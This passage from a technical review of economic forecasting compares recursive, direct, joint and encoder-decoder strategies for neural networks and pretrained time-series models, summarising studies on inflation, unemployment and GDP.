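| Months of the quarter already published | Share of the variance still unknown |
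|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| One | 26% |
| Two | 5% |

In the Portuguese study described earlier, only one month of industrial production was available at day 60. In this example, that month and the previous quarter determine about 75% of the variance, so an error in the filled-in months has a limited effect. For a quarter one year ahead, all five growth rates are unknown, and the bridge equation is useful only if the indicator forecasts meet Ashley's condition.

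*Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) estimates Singapore's current GDP growth from about 70 variables on prices, production, trade, employment and population, with data starting in 1990. Its models learn the mapping to GDP directly and include penalised regressions, principal-component methods and two kinds of neural network. These three groups typically had errors 40 to 60 percent below those of a random walk, an AR(3) and a dynamic factor model. The random walk and the AR(3) use only past GDP, so part of the improvement over them comes from the extra data. The improvement over the factor model is better evidence for the methods themselves. But penalised linear regressions reduced errors about as much as the neural networks did, so the results do not show that a neural network is needed to relate the indicators to GDP.

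### Learning an economic quantity from the target

Principal components are computed only from the inputs, so the leading ones may not help forecast the target. Suppose a dataset has two uncorrelated indicators of economic activity, $a$ with variance 4 and $b$ with variance 1, and inflation depends only on $b$. The first principal component is $a$, because it varies more. A forecaster who uses only this component will find no relation between it and inflation.

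The same problem affects the *Phillips curve*, the relation between inflation and how hard the economy is running. Economists usually measure the latter by the *output gap*, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. They can't observe the gap, so they usually estimate it from the trend in GDP or unemployment and then put the estimate into an inflation regression. If the estimate equals the true gap plus unrelated noise, the fitted slope is too small, as it was with noisy feature forecasts. If the estimates get noisier over time, the Phillips curve can therefore appear to flatten when it hasn't.

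Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, removes the separate first stage. The design, called a hemisphere neural network, sorts the inputs into groups, gives each group its own network, and combines only their outputs:

$$\hat\pi_{t+s} = h_0(t) + \theta(t)\,E(\text{expectations}_t) + \gamma(t)\,g(\text{activity}_t) + \zeta(t)\,c(\text{commodities}_t).$$

The activity group contains series on jobs, industrial production and the national accounts, and its output $g$ serves as the gap. The expectations group contains surveys and past prices, and the commodities group covers mainly oil, gas and metals. The term $h_0(t)$ and the coefficients $\theta$, $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ come from small networks whose only input is the date, so the Phillips curve can steepen or flatten over time.

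Training adjusts all these networks together to minimise the squared error of the inflation forecast. For a weight $w$ inside the activity network, the gradient of that squared error is

$$-2\,(\pi_{t+s}-\hat\pi_{t+s})\;\gamma(t)\;\frac{\partial g}{\partial w}.$$

A change in how the network summarises activity is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the inflation forecast. In the example with two indicators, the network would learn to use $b$ and ignore $a$. The right-hand side uses only data up to date $t$, so the forecast doesn't require a future value of the gap. It is a direct forecast with an interpretable middle layer, not a two-stage forecast.

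The interpretation assumes that the groups affect inflation separately, so high expectations can't change the effect of a tight labour market within a given quarter. It also assumes that $\gamma$ depends only on time. Without such a restriction, one couldn't tell a large gap with a small coefficient from a small gap with a large one. Even then, doubling $g$ and halving $\gamma$ leaves the forecast unchanged, so Goulet Coulombe sets the scale by giving $g$ the same standard deviation as the Congressional Budget Office's output gap. The resulting "gap" is whatever function of the activity series helps to predict inflation, which may not be what a central bank means by the term.

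The data are the US series in FRED-QD plus survey expectations. The design has more than two million parameters, so Goulet Coulombe uses several safeguards against overfitting. Each network trains on a random 85 percent of the sample, drawn in blocks of six quarters, and stops when its error on the other 15 percent is lowest. The forecast averages the outputs of 50 such networks.

With training data ending in 2019, the model forecast annualised inflation of more than 4.5 percent from the last quarter of 2020 onwards. Conventional Phillips curves, with their small coefficients, gave nearly flat forecasts. But the network's forecasts for 2020 were much too low because the activity component collapsed with the lockdowns. Goulet Coulombe repeated the exercise with past inflation as the only input to the expectations group. The estimated contribution of expectations was similar for most of the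 sample, but the altered model missed the jump in 2021. Much of the original model's success in 2021 therefore came from the other data on prices and expectations, in addition to the learned gap.

The network's training data exclude the inflation surge, but the surge may have influenced its design, since Goulet Coulombe finished the first draft in October 2021, when inflation was already rising. The results for the previous decade are more reassuring on this point, because the learned gap closes quickly after the 2008 recession and then stays slightly negative, whether training ends in 2007 or includes later data.

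*Inflation Unpacked* (Allon-Pineda, 2026) applied the same design to quarterly data from the Philippines. Commodity prices explained much of the short-term movement in inflation, including during the 2014–2015 oil glut and the supply disruptions of 2021–2022, while real activity mattered more over the medium term. The component for long-run expectations stayed between about 3.5 and 4.5 percent. Allon-Pineda regards this as broadly consistent with the central bank's target range of 2 to 4 percent, although the middle of the estimated range is at the top of the target. The component also moved in line with surveys of businesses and professional forecasters, which supports interpreting it as a measure of expectations but does not show that it makes the inflation forecast more accurate.

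## How neural networks produce forecasts for several horizons

When a neural network forecasts months one to twelve together, the forecasts can share hidden units. For example, a unit that responds to a fall in recent inflation can feed the forecasts for every month, so data for all twelve horizons help to estimate its weights. Linear regressions do not benefit from joint fitting in this way. If the regressions for all twelve months use the same predictors and dates, least squares gives the same coefficients whether the forecaster fits them separately or as one system. Sharing hidden units makes several designs possible between the recursive and direct strategies.

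### Training objectives for a twelve-month forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to forecast inflation for each of the next twelve months, using networks with twelve lags as inputs and one hidden layer of five units. Let $m(z_t;\theta)$ be a network's output for the lags $z_t$ and weights $\theta$, and let $m^{(h)}$ be the result of running it $h$ times, feeding each forecast back in as an input. The table gives the squared error that training minimises, summed over past dates $t$. The formulas follow the review by Ben Taieb and Atiya.

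| Design | Squared error to minimise | Networks | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, one-step training | $(y_{t+1}-m(z_t;\theta))^2$ | 1 | 71 |
| Recursive, trained through the horizon | $\frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}(y_{t+h}-m^{(h)}(z_t;\theta))^2$ | 1 | 71 |
| Direct | $(y_{t+h}-m_h(z_t;\theta_h))^2$, for each month $h$ | 12 | 852 |
| Joint | $\frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}(y_{t+h}-m_h(z_t;\theta))^2$ | 1 | 137 |
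| Blocks of three months | $\frac{1}{3}\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{block}}(y_{t+h}-m_h(z_t;\theta_{\text{block}}))^2$, for each block | 4 | 332 |
| DirRec | $(y_{t+h}-m_h(\hat y_{t+h-1},\dots,\hat y_{t+1},z_t;\theta_h))^2$, for each month $h$ | 12 | 1,182 |
| RECTIFY | $(y_{t+h}-\hat a^{(h)}(z_t)-m_h(z_t;\theta_h))^2$, for each month $h$ | 12, plus an AR(12) | 865 |

In the RECTIFY row, $\hat a^{(h)}$ is a fitted linear autoregression run $h$ times. As calculated earlier, a one-step network of this size has 71 parameters, and each additional output adds six. The direct design has six times as many parameters as the joint one, but it has 60 hidden units compared with the joint design's five. Five shared units may be too few if near months depend on different features of the past than distant months do.

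Training a recursive network through the horizon changes what its weights are good at. Take the earlier moving-average example, in which neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5 and months two apart have none. One-step training of an AR(1) gives a slope of 0.5. Training it on the first two months together means choosing the slope $c$ that minimises

$$(1-c+c^2)+(1+c^4),$$

which gives $c\approx0.385$. The excess error at two months falls from 6.25 percent of the series variance to 2.2 percent, while the error at one month rises by 1.3 percent of the variance.

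This training is harder to carry out. With one lag, the effect of a weight on the two-month forecast is

$$\frac{d m^{(2)}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{\hat y_{t+1}} + m'(\hat y_{t+1})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{y_t}.$$

The weight affects the second forecast both directly and through the first forecast, which is an input to the second step. By month twelve, the formula for the weight's effect contains products of up to eleven slopes, which can become very large or almost vanish. The forecast must also come from applying the same one-step function repeatedly. In Ben Taieb and Atiya's simulations, this restriction produced more bias than the joint strategy, though they tested through-horizon training only with nearest neighbours.

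Forecasting in blocks is a compromise between direct and joint forecasting. A block length of one month gives the direct strategy, and a length of twelve gives the joint one. With three-month blocks, the large errors at month twelve can't dominate the training of the network for months one to three. In a recursive version, a single network forecasts three months at a time and runs four times. It has 83 parameters and feeds forecasts back three times instead of eleven.

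DirRec gives each month its own network and adds the earlier forecasts to its inputs. Published descriptions differ on what those added inputs are during training. Ben Taieb and Atiya use forecasts, as in the table. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, instead train each model on the actual intermediate values and substitute forecasts when predicting. The network for month three is then a one-step model with two extra lags, and it has the usual problem of a recursive model when forecasts replace the data. If training uses forecasts, the extra inputs contain no new information, because they are computed from $z_t$. They would be redundant in a linear model with the same lags, but they may still help a small network by supplying ready-made nonlinear functions of the lags.

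RECTIFY starts from a recursive linear forecast and uses a second model to estimate that forecast's error at each horizon. In the moving-average example, the linear recursion predicts $0.25\,y_T$ two months ahead and the ideal correction is $-0.25\,y_T$. If the correction were an ordinary regression on the same lags, the sum would equal the direct forecast. The advantage comes from restraining the correction, which keeps the result close to the recursive forecast when there is little data. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, found that RECTIFY was at least comparable to the better of the two basic strategies on simulated series and on series from two forecasting competitions. *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts* (2014) builds the correction by boosting, where stopping early keeps it small.

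### Encoders, decoders and the training mismatch

An *encoder-decoder* network has two parts. The encoder turns the observed history into a vector of numbers, and the decoder turns that vector into forecasts. A recurrent decoder does this one month at a time:

$$s_h = D(s_{h-1},\,\hat y_{T+h-1}), \qquad \hat y_{T+h} = o(s_h).$$

Here $s_0$ is the encoder's final state, $\hat y_T$ is the last observed value, $D$ updates the state and $o$ converts it into a forecast. This is a recursive strategy with added memory, because the state can carry information that the point forecasts leave out. Alternatively, the decoder can be an ordinary network that outputs all twelve months from $s_0$, which is the joint strategy. According to its documentation, Nixtla's software library NeuralForecast offers both options for the same recurrent encoder, so a recurrent model doesn't necessarily forecast recursively.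 The documentation calls the joint strategy "direct".

Developers often train step-by-step decoders by *teacher forcing*, which means giving the decoder the true value for month one when it predicts month two. According to the survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026), this generally makes training more stable. But in use, the true value for month one doesn't exist yet, so the decoder receives its own forecast instead.

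When a decoder trained on actual monthly inflation runs on its own forecasts, its inputs soon vary much less than the data it was trained on. For an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8, the standard deviation of six-month-ahead forecasts is only 26 percent of the series' own. This mismatch does no harm if the model is linear and correct. Otherwise, it produces the errors already described for recursive forecasts, namely plug-in bias and one-step coefficients that are wrong for longer horizons.

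One remedy is *scheduled sampling*, which Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed in 2015. Training begins with true values and then replaces a growing share of them, chosen at random, with the decoder's own forecasts. This makes training more like actual use, but the decoder must apply the same function to both kinds of input. In the moving-average example, the best multiplier for next month is 0.5 if the input is an observed value and 0 if it is a forecast. Unless the decoder has information that distinguishes the two, it will learn a multiplier between 0 and 0.5.

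Training through the horizon avoids mixing the two, but the gradients are more difficult. Another option is to leave training unchanged and use the Monte Carlo method described earlier, whose random draws make the inputs as jagged as real data. With 1,000 simulated paths, however, a twelve-month forecast takes 12,000 decoder steps. Many designers have instead shortened the chain of forecasts or removed it.

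### How pretrained models forecast

A *pretrained time-series model* is trained once on a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without refitting. Most current models divide a series into *patches*, groups of consecutive values, and process each patch as a single item. The original Chronos, from 2024, worked with individual values. It rounded each value to one of a fixed set of levels and generated forecasts one value at a time.

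*Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model family from the company Mistral, describes how designs have changed since then. The table follows that account and adds Chronos and Kairos.

| How the model produces a forecast | Examples |
|---|---|
| One value at a time | Chronos (2024) |
| One patch at a time, feeding each back | TimesFM (2024), Timer (2024), Toto (2025) |
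| Several patches at a time, feeding back if more are needed | Kairos (2025) |
| The whole horizon in one pass, up to a maximum length | TiRex (2025), Chronos-2 (2025), Toto-2.0 (2026), Falcon-2.0 (2026), TimesFM-3 (2026), Timestral (2026) |

The patch-by-patch models forecast recursively in blocks. The newer models forecast jointly and differ mainly in how they learn to do so. Chronos-2 and Falcon-2.0 append empty future positions to the observed series and fill them all at once. Each training example therefore covers only one starting date and one horizon.

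TiRex, Toto-2.0 and TimesFM-3 train the network to forecast further ahead by hiding some of the patches in each series. If patch 3 is hidden, the network must forecast patch 4 from patches 1 and 2, which is two patches ahead. But patch 3 stays hidden when the network forecasts patch 5, even though a real forecaster would have its values by then. Timestral avoids this by keeping two entries for each patch during training, one with the actual values and one blank entry where the forecast goes. This roughly doubles the number of entries the network processes.

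Developers have moved away from recursive forecasting mainly because its errors compound and it requires more computation. *Kairos* (2025) gives both reasons for producing several patches in parallel, and *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) gives them for producing the entire horizon jointly. *One Patch, Three Roles* (2026) focuses mainly on speed. It trains a model to output several patches at once by imitating an existing model's recursive forecasts, so even a perfect imitation would reproduce the errors that compound in those forecasts.

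Some evidence suggests that fewer steps also improve accuracy. Kim, Lee and Song (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models*, report that longer output patches in TimesFM steadily improved long-horizon accuracy on average. In their own experiments, they ran Chronos-2 on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, keeping the weights fixed and varying how many 16-value patches the model produced before feeding them back. None of the fixed schedules they tried beat a single pass, and feeding back after every patch was significantly worse.

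This experiment provides limited evidence against recursion because it used Chronos-2, which had been trained to output whole horizons, and fed back point forecasts, which introduces plug-in bias. A model trained recursively might have done better.

Kim and colleagues also trained a selector to choose a schedule for each forecast. Choosing the best schedule in hindsight would have reduced the average error by 3.25 percent across the benchmark and by 9.13 percent on the 19 tasks with the longest horizons. The selector reduced it by 0.20 and 0.68 percent respectively, and made forecasting about 100 times slower on those 19 tasks. Some of the gain from hindsight comes from random noise rather than real differences between schedules, so no selector could achieve all of it.

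Timestral's largest version ranked first on three general benchmarks, including fev-bench, among the models Petralia and colleagues compared. The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the output design, because the models also differ in size and training data. Timestral, for example, was trained first on synthetic series alone and then on a mixture of real and synthetic ones.

Much of this debate is irrelevant to monthly forecasts one year ahead. Chronos-2 has patches of 16 values and Timestral has patches of 32, so all twelve months fit into one patch and the model doesn't need to feed any forecasts back. The forecast horizon also fit into one patch in 34 of the 100 fev-bench tasks in Kim and colleagues' study. Timestral feeds its median forecasts back only beyond 1,024 steps, or about 85 years of monthly data.

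Timestral gives 21 quantiles for each future date, such as the value that inflation has a 10 percent chance of falling below. These quantiles describe each month separately, so they do not show how inflation is correlated between months. To calculate a range for the price level a year ahead, a forecaster must get that correlation from another source, such as simulated paths from a recursive model, or forecast the twelve-month change itself.

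### Comparisons on general benchmarks

Early tests of these strategies led to conflicting conclusions, partly because many used only a few series. *Time Series Prediction using DirRec Strategy* (Sorjamaa and Lendasse, 2006) introduced DirRec and tested it on two series, the Santa Fe competition series and Polish electricity demand. On both, DirRec's average test error was about 20 percent lower than the direct strategy's and less than a third of the recursive strategy's.

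Five years later, Ben Taieb and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on 111 series from the NN5 forecasting competition. Each series records daily withdrawals from a British cash machine over 735 days, and the task is to forecast the next 56 days. The table gives errors as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome. The models use all the candidate lags, and each forecast is an average across models with different settings.

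| Strategy | Seasonal pattern left in | Seasonal pattern removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 23.7 | 21.4 |
| Direct | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| DirRec | 40.4 | 21.6 |
| Joint | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Blocks | 22.3 | 20.2 |

Ben Taieb and colleagues tested twelve combinations of data preparation and model selection on the final 56 days. A joint or block design had the lowest error in all twelve, and the recursive strategy beat the direct one in nine. DirRec performed badly whenever the seasonal pattern was left in the data, even with inputs selected beforehand, so its success on two series did not extend to this test.

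These results provide little evidence about neural networks, because every strategy in the study used a form of nearest neighbours. A joint nearest-neighbour forecast preserves a weekly pattern because it averages whole 56-day stretches that followed similar episodes, whereas a neural network has no built-in way of doing so.

In *Stratify*, Green, Stevens and colleagues (2024) extended RECTIFY so that any strategy can supply the base forecast and any other can correct it. They tested five types of model on 18 datasets, at horizons from 10 to 80 steps. The best new combination beat the best existing strategy in more than 84 percent of 1,080 experiments, but no single strategy was best everywhere. The 84 percent figure is partly due to the number of combinations tried. At a horizon of 10, there are about a hundred combinations and only about ten existing designs, so the best combination will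 often win by luck.

Macroeconomic series differ from these benchmarks in ways that affect the ranking. Cash withdrawals repeat a weekly pattern, and two years of data contain about 105 examples of it. A model of the business cycle has far fewer examples to learn from, since the United States had nine recessions between 1960 and 2020. Statistical agencies also remove seasonal patterns from most headline series. In the NN5 results above, removing the seasonal pattern cut the joint strategy's lead over the recursive one from 2.2 points to 1.1.

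Kim and colleagues' selector similarly made most of its gains in energy series, with small or no gains in other domains. Breaks are another difference, because a change in central bank policy can make earlier patterns a poor guide.

Even the NN5 error measure works poorly for inflation. If monthly inflation is 0.1 percent and the forecast is −0.05 percent, the miss is only 0.15 percentage points, but the measure divides it by the average of the forecast and the outcome, 0.025, which gives an error of 600 percent.

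## Evidence from neural networks on prices, unemployment and output

Most researchers who forecast macroeconomic series with neural networks choose one strategy and compare the network with other kinds of model. Kock and Teräsvirta (2011), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables using Neural Network Models*, instead used the same kind of network with both strategies, extending to nonlinear models the comparison that Marcellino and colleagues made for linear ones. They forecast consumer prices and unemployment 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead in the G7 and four Scandinavian countries. Most of the series begin in the 1960s and end around December 2009. For most series, they made 240 monthly forecasts at each horizon.

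### Choosing hidden units by regression

Fitting a network usually means adjusting all its weights at once by numerical search, which can go wrong if no one monitors it. Kock and Teräsvirta avoided this search by using a method that Halbert White proposed in 2006. They drew the weights inside 600 candidate hidden units at random and left them fixed. Each unit is then a known S-shaped function of six lags, and the network is linear in the remaining coefficients, so choosing hidden units is the same problem as choosing predictors for a regression. The six lags are also candidates, so the procedure can select an ordinary autoregression.

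There are usually more candidates than observations, so least squares cannot include them all. Kock and Teräsvirta compared three ways of choosing:

- *QuickNet* repeatedly adds the candidate most correlated with the current residuals, up to a limit of ten, and then uses cross-validation to decide which to keep.
- The *Marginal Bridge Estimator* (MBE) looks at each candidate separately and applies a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.
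- *Autometrics* starts from large models and deletes candidates that are not statistically significant.

The recursive forecasts average over bootstrapped shocks, so plug-in bias should not explain any loss of accuracy.

Before turning to real data, they simulated 500 series from a network with two hidden units and placed those two units among 1,000 other candidates, so that the true model could be selected. Autometrics recovered the most terms of the true model. Two years ahead, the RMSFE of its recursive forecasts was 7 percent above that of the true model, while the RMSFE of its direct forecasts was 36 percent above. QuickNet recovered fewer terms, and its recursive and direct forecasts were about equally accurate. These results agree with the linear theory, in which the recursive strategy is better when the one-step model is close to correct.

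### Forecasts that exploded

On real data, the networks occasionally produced absurd forecasts. The table gives RMSFEs for consumer prices relative to a recursive linear autoregression, averaged over the countries. All the models predict changes in the logarithm of the price index.

| | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickNet, recursive | 17 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| QuickNet, direct | 17 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
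| MBE, recursive | 1.02 | 2 million | 1 million |
| MBE, direct | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Autometrics, recursive | 258 | 2 billion | 10 billion |
| Autometrics, direct | 258 | 2,464 | 20 |

Kock and Teräsvirta trace the problem to pairs of nearly identical hidden units. Suppose the outputs of two units never differ by more than 0.001 in past data, and the regression gives them coefficients of 1,000 and −1,000. Their combined contribution has never exceeded 1, but if next month's inputs make the outputs differ by 0.05, it jumps to 50. A few such forecasts are enough to produce the averages in the table, because the RMSFE squares every error.

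Running the model recursively makes this worse, because an unusual forecast becomes an input and may lie outside the range in which the two units gave similar outputs. The hidden units are bounded, but their outputs are multiplied by coefficients that can be enormous. The MBE rows show the effect of recursion most clearly. One month ahead, these models were only 2 percent less accurate than the benchmark, but they produced absurd forecasts when run three times. The direct MBE forecasts of price changes needed no correction at any horizon.

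Direct forecasts can also produce very large errors, because a direct model can also contain near-identical units. For unemployment at the twelve-month horizon, the average RMSFE of the direct Autometrics forecasts was about 200 million times the benchmark's, and that of the direct QuickNet forecasts was about 250 times the benchmark's.

Kock and Teräsvirta handled these forecasts with two *insanity filters*. Both replace a forecast when the predicted change over the horizon is larger than any change over the same number of months in the data used for fitting. The first, from Swanson and White, substitutes the latest observed value, and the second substitutes the forecast from the linear autoregression. A forecaster could use either in real time, since neither uses the outcome.

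The second filter worked slightly better than the first on recursive price forecasts a year ahead. It lowered the Autometrics ratio from 10 billion to 1.11, while the first lowered it to 1.17. But a filtered network is partly a linear model, so a ratio near 1 doesn't mean the network itself forecast about as well as the benchmark.

### A gain for prices but not for unemployment

The next table gives the twelve-month results after the second filter. The recursive linear autoregression in monthly changes is the benchmark throughout, so its ratio is 1.00.

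| | Changes, recursive | Changes, direct | Levels, recursive | Levels, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer prices** | | | | |
| Linear autoregression | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| MBE network | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| QuickNet network | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Autometrics network | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| **Unemployment** | | | | |
| Linear autoregression | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
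| MBE network | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| QuickNet network | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Autometrics network | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

For models of price changes, switching the linear autoregression from recursive to direct forecasts cut the RMSFE by 27 percent. Replacing the direct linear model with the best of these three networks cut it by less than one more percentage point. That network was also close to linear, with fewer than three terms on average, only about one of which was a hidden unit.

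On average, direct forecasting did not improve unemployment forecasts, and no network beat the linear benchmark. There were exceptions in individual countries, such as Italy, where direct forecasts of changes in unemployment were about 10 percent more accurate than the benchmark.

Marcellino and colleagues found the same division with linear models. Direct forecasts helped with prices, wages and money when the models had few lags, but did not help with other series. Kock and Teräsvirta used six lags, which is few by that standard. For the United States alone, their direct linear forecasts of price changes had a ratio of 0.95 at twelve months. Squaring this gives a relative MSFE of 0.90, close to the 0.87 that Marcellino and colleagues reported for their price group with four lags. The larger average gain therefore comes mostly from other countries.

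Some of the 27 percent may be due to extra data in the direct model's inputs. The recursive model uses the last six monthly price changes. The direct model predicts the twelve-month change from the twelve-month changes ending in each of the last six months, which together cover 17 months of inflation. Marcellino and colleagues had found that adding lags to a recursive price model helped more than switching to direct forecasts, but Kock and Teräsvirta did not try a recursive model with more lags. Twelve-month changes also cancel out a stable seasonal pattern, which six monthly changes cannot fully describe, so the direct model would have had a further advantage if the price indexes were not seasonally adjusted.

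The models in levels provide a fairer comparison, because both strategies use the same six observations. For these models, direct forecasting lowered the twelve-month RMSFE by 17 percent for the linear model and 12 percent for the MBE and QuickNet networks, but raised it by 11 percent for Autometrics. So the direct strategy usually helped even with equal information, though by less than the results for changes suggest. Nonlinearity also seems to have mattered more in levels. The direct MBE network, which contained all six linear lags and an average of 1.2 hidden units, had an RMSFE 11 percent below that of the direct linear model.

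The benchmark was also weak. A forecast that prices would not change over the next year had an average RMSFE only 13 percent above the recursive autoregression's. In Japan, that forecast was more accurate than every model in levels. One possible reason is that the estimation samples include the high inflation of the 1970s. A recursive model with short lags returns quickly to the historical average, which was too high for much of the test period.

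Kock and Teräsvirta's significance tests favour direct forecasts of price changes at six and twelve months, with p-values of practically zero. These p-values overstate the certainty, because forecasts for overlapping twelve-month periods miss many of the same shocks, as do forecasts for countries that import the same oil. But the result is hard to dismiss, because the direct forecasts beat the recursive ones in all 11 countries.

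The journal version, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables Using Neural Network Models* (Kock and Teräsvirta, 2016), covers only consumer prices, so the contrast with unemployment comes from the working paper. In *Forecasting performances of three automated modelling techniques during the economic crisis 2007–2009*, Kock and Teräsvirta (2014) applied the three selection methods to industrial production and unemployment to find out which method forecasts best in a crisis.

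### Studies of a single strategy

In an earlier study, *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions, and neural networks* (2004; journal version 2005), Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros used the recursive strategy on a wider range of data, 47 monthly series from the G7 economies. They compared types of model rather than strategies. The smooth transition autoregression, which shifts gradually between two linear regimes, generally beat the linear model. Results for neural networks were mixed. At long horizons, networks fitted with Bayesian regularisation, which keeps weights close to zero unless the data strongly support larger ones, beat networks built up one hidden unit at a time.

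That result fits Kock and Teräsvirta's test, where running the models repeatedly magnified the forecast errors caused by very large coefficients. The hierarchical networks for consumer price components were also recursive, and again nobody compared them with a direct version.

Cook and Smalter Hall (2017), in *Macroeconomic Indicator Forecasting with Deep Neural Networks*, forecast US unemployment by combining elements of both strategies. They trained a separate network for each horizon, as in the direct strategy, but their encoder-decoder extrapolates to that horizon step by step inside the network. They compared it with a recurrent network and a fully connected network, which both predict the target month in one step. All three models took the last 36 months of unemployment and its first and second differences as inputs. The training data ran from 1963 to 1996, and the test period started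 in 1997. The table gives mean absolute errors in hundredths of a percentage point.

| | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 18 | 31 | 62 |
| Recurrent network | 27 | 47 | 102 |
| Fully connected network | 25 | 44 | 87 |
| Direct linear autoregression | 33 | 49 | 91 |
| Median professional forecast | 23 | 36 | 63 |

At twelve months, the encoder-decoder's error was 39 percent below the recurrent network's. Its error also varied much less across 30 training runs from different starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 20.7 for the recurrent network. This is the best evidence from these studies that stepping through the intermediate months can help if training targets the final horizon. It is not conclusive, because the recurrent network also had several extra layers after its recurrent part, which could have made it harder to train.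 Cook and Smalter Hall did not test the ordinary recursive strategy, in which a network is trained to forecast one month ahead and run repeatedly.

A year ahead, the encoder-decoder beat the median professional forecast of unemployment by only about 2 percent. Its lead was much larger at short horizons, but the timing of the data may partly explain this. For the current period, its mean error was only 0.044 percentage points, although the monthly rate is published in steps of 0.1. An error this small could mean that the network used figures released after the forecasters had replied. The test also used the final version of the data, although revisions to the unemployment rate are small.

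*Predicting Inflation with Neural Networks* (Paranhos, 2021) used the direct strategy to forecast US consumer price inflation 1 to 24 months ahead. Some of the networks were recurrent, but they applied the recurrence only to past months and produced the forecast for the chosen horizon in one step. Paranhos fitted separate weights for each horizon and averaged the forecasts from 1,400 trainings with different starting weights. The test period ran from August 2006 to October 2019.

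The networks gave little or no reliable improvement over an AR(1) at horizons of up to six months. At twelve months, the best recurrent network's RMSFE was 8 percent lower than the AR(1)'s, and at 24 months, four of the five networks were 8 to 11 percent more accurate. Those gains were statistically significant, but the test period contains only six non-overlapping 24-month stretches. An AR(1) is also a weak benchmark for inflation at such long horizons because it uses only one lag.

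The gains at 24 months do not seem to depend on the recurrent design. A feed-forward network that used only consumer price data had an RMSFE 9 percent below the AR(1)'s, the same as a recurrent network that used all of FRED-MD. The recurrent design did help when the inputs were the many non-price series, where the recurrent network's RMSFE was 8 percent below the AR(1)'s and the feed-forward network's was 1 percent below. Paranhos suggests that the number of weights may explain the difference, because the feed-forward network needs new weights for every lag of every series and had almost 15 times as many. Paranhos did not test a recursive forecasting strategy.

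### Networks for unemployment risk

Recent work has moved from forecasting a single value to forecasting a range of outcomes. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) used 130 US series to forecast quantiles of the change in unemployment, such as the 95 percent quantile, the value that the change has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. They fitted models to forecast directly, mainly one month ahead and, as a check, twelve months ahead.

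The direct strategy is a natural choice for forecasting quantiles because repeatedly feeding a quantile back into the model gives the wrong answer. For an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8 and normal shocks of variance 1, starting at its mean, the 95 percent quantile for next month is 1.64. Feeding that value back and adding another 1.64 each month gives 7.7 by month twelve, while the true quantile is 2.7. The result is too high because this method adds a one-in-twenty shock every month. A recursive forecaster would instead have to simulate many paths and take the quantile of the results.

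Chi and colleagues used the data to choose between linear models and networks with one or two hidden layers. They set the size of the network and the strength of the penalty on its weights using forecasts for 1980 to 1999, then tested the models on later data. At the same moderate level of complexity, the networks reduced the one-month-ahead loss for the 95 percent quantile by 29 percent and the linear models reduced it by 28 percent, both relative to a constant quantile estimated from past data. For the median, the reductions were 6 percent for the networks and 7 percent for the linear models.

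The penalty affected the loss far more than the hidden layers did. Without it, the network's loss for the 95 percent quantile was 30 percent higher than the constant's, and the linear model's was 28 percent higher. These one-month results cannot show whether the recursive or direct strategy is better, but they are consistent with Kock and Teräsvirta's findings for unemployment, where the networks with the fewest terms did best when the models used changes and none beat the linear benchmark.

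### Retraining on forecasts

The average gain of 33 percent that Łapiński and Ziółkowski report comes, as explained earlier, from a method that is not direct in the usual sense. Their experiment compares two ways of running an ensemble that includes a recurrent network, exponential smoothing, a straight line, a quadratic curve and a constant growth rate. The benchmark fits these models once and extrapolates. The new method works in three stages:

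1. Forecast the first year and combine the models' forecasts in a weighted average.
2. Add that average to the data as though it had happened, retrain every model, and forecast up to year five.
3. Add those forecasts too, retrain again, and forecast the remaining years.

Łapiński and Ziółkowski attribute part of the gain to the larger training set. But the added observations are computed from the existing data, so they contain no new information about the economy. Adding a straight line's own forecasts to its data and refitting it would not change the line, because the new points already lie on it. Retraining changes the forecasts here because the added points come from the whole ensemble, which pulls each model towards the others.

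The weights are circular in the same way. Each model's weight depends on its accuracy over the latest fifth of the available data. The monthly consumer price series has 110 real observations for training. By the third stage, the method has added 60 forecasts, so the latest fifth is 34 months, all of them forecasts. The weights for the remaining twenty years therefore favor models that match the ensemble's earlier forecasts, whether or not those forecasts were accurate.

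Pulling the models together could still help by limiting extreme extrapolations, and the pattern of gains suggests that it did. The average gain was 51 percent in the twelve economic datasets where the benchmark's average error was above 80 percent, and 13 percent in the other seven, where the error was below 25 percent. Errors are expressed as fractions, so the benchmark's average error of 10.65 for monthly employment was more than ten times the size of the forecast. Retraining reduced this to 3.46, which is still too large for the forecasts to be of any use.

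The study provides no evidence about forecasts one year ahead, because the first retraining comes only after the first year of economic forecasts. Until then, the two methods are the same, apart from any randomness in training the recurrent network. The study averages errors over horizons of up to 25 years for monthly consumer prices and up to 50 years for annual population.

### Pretrained models on US monthly data

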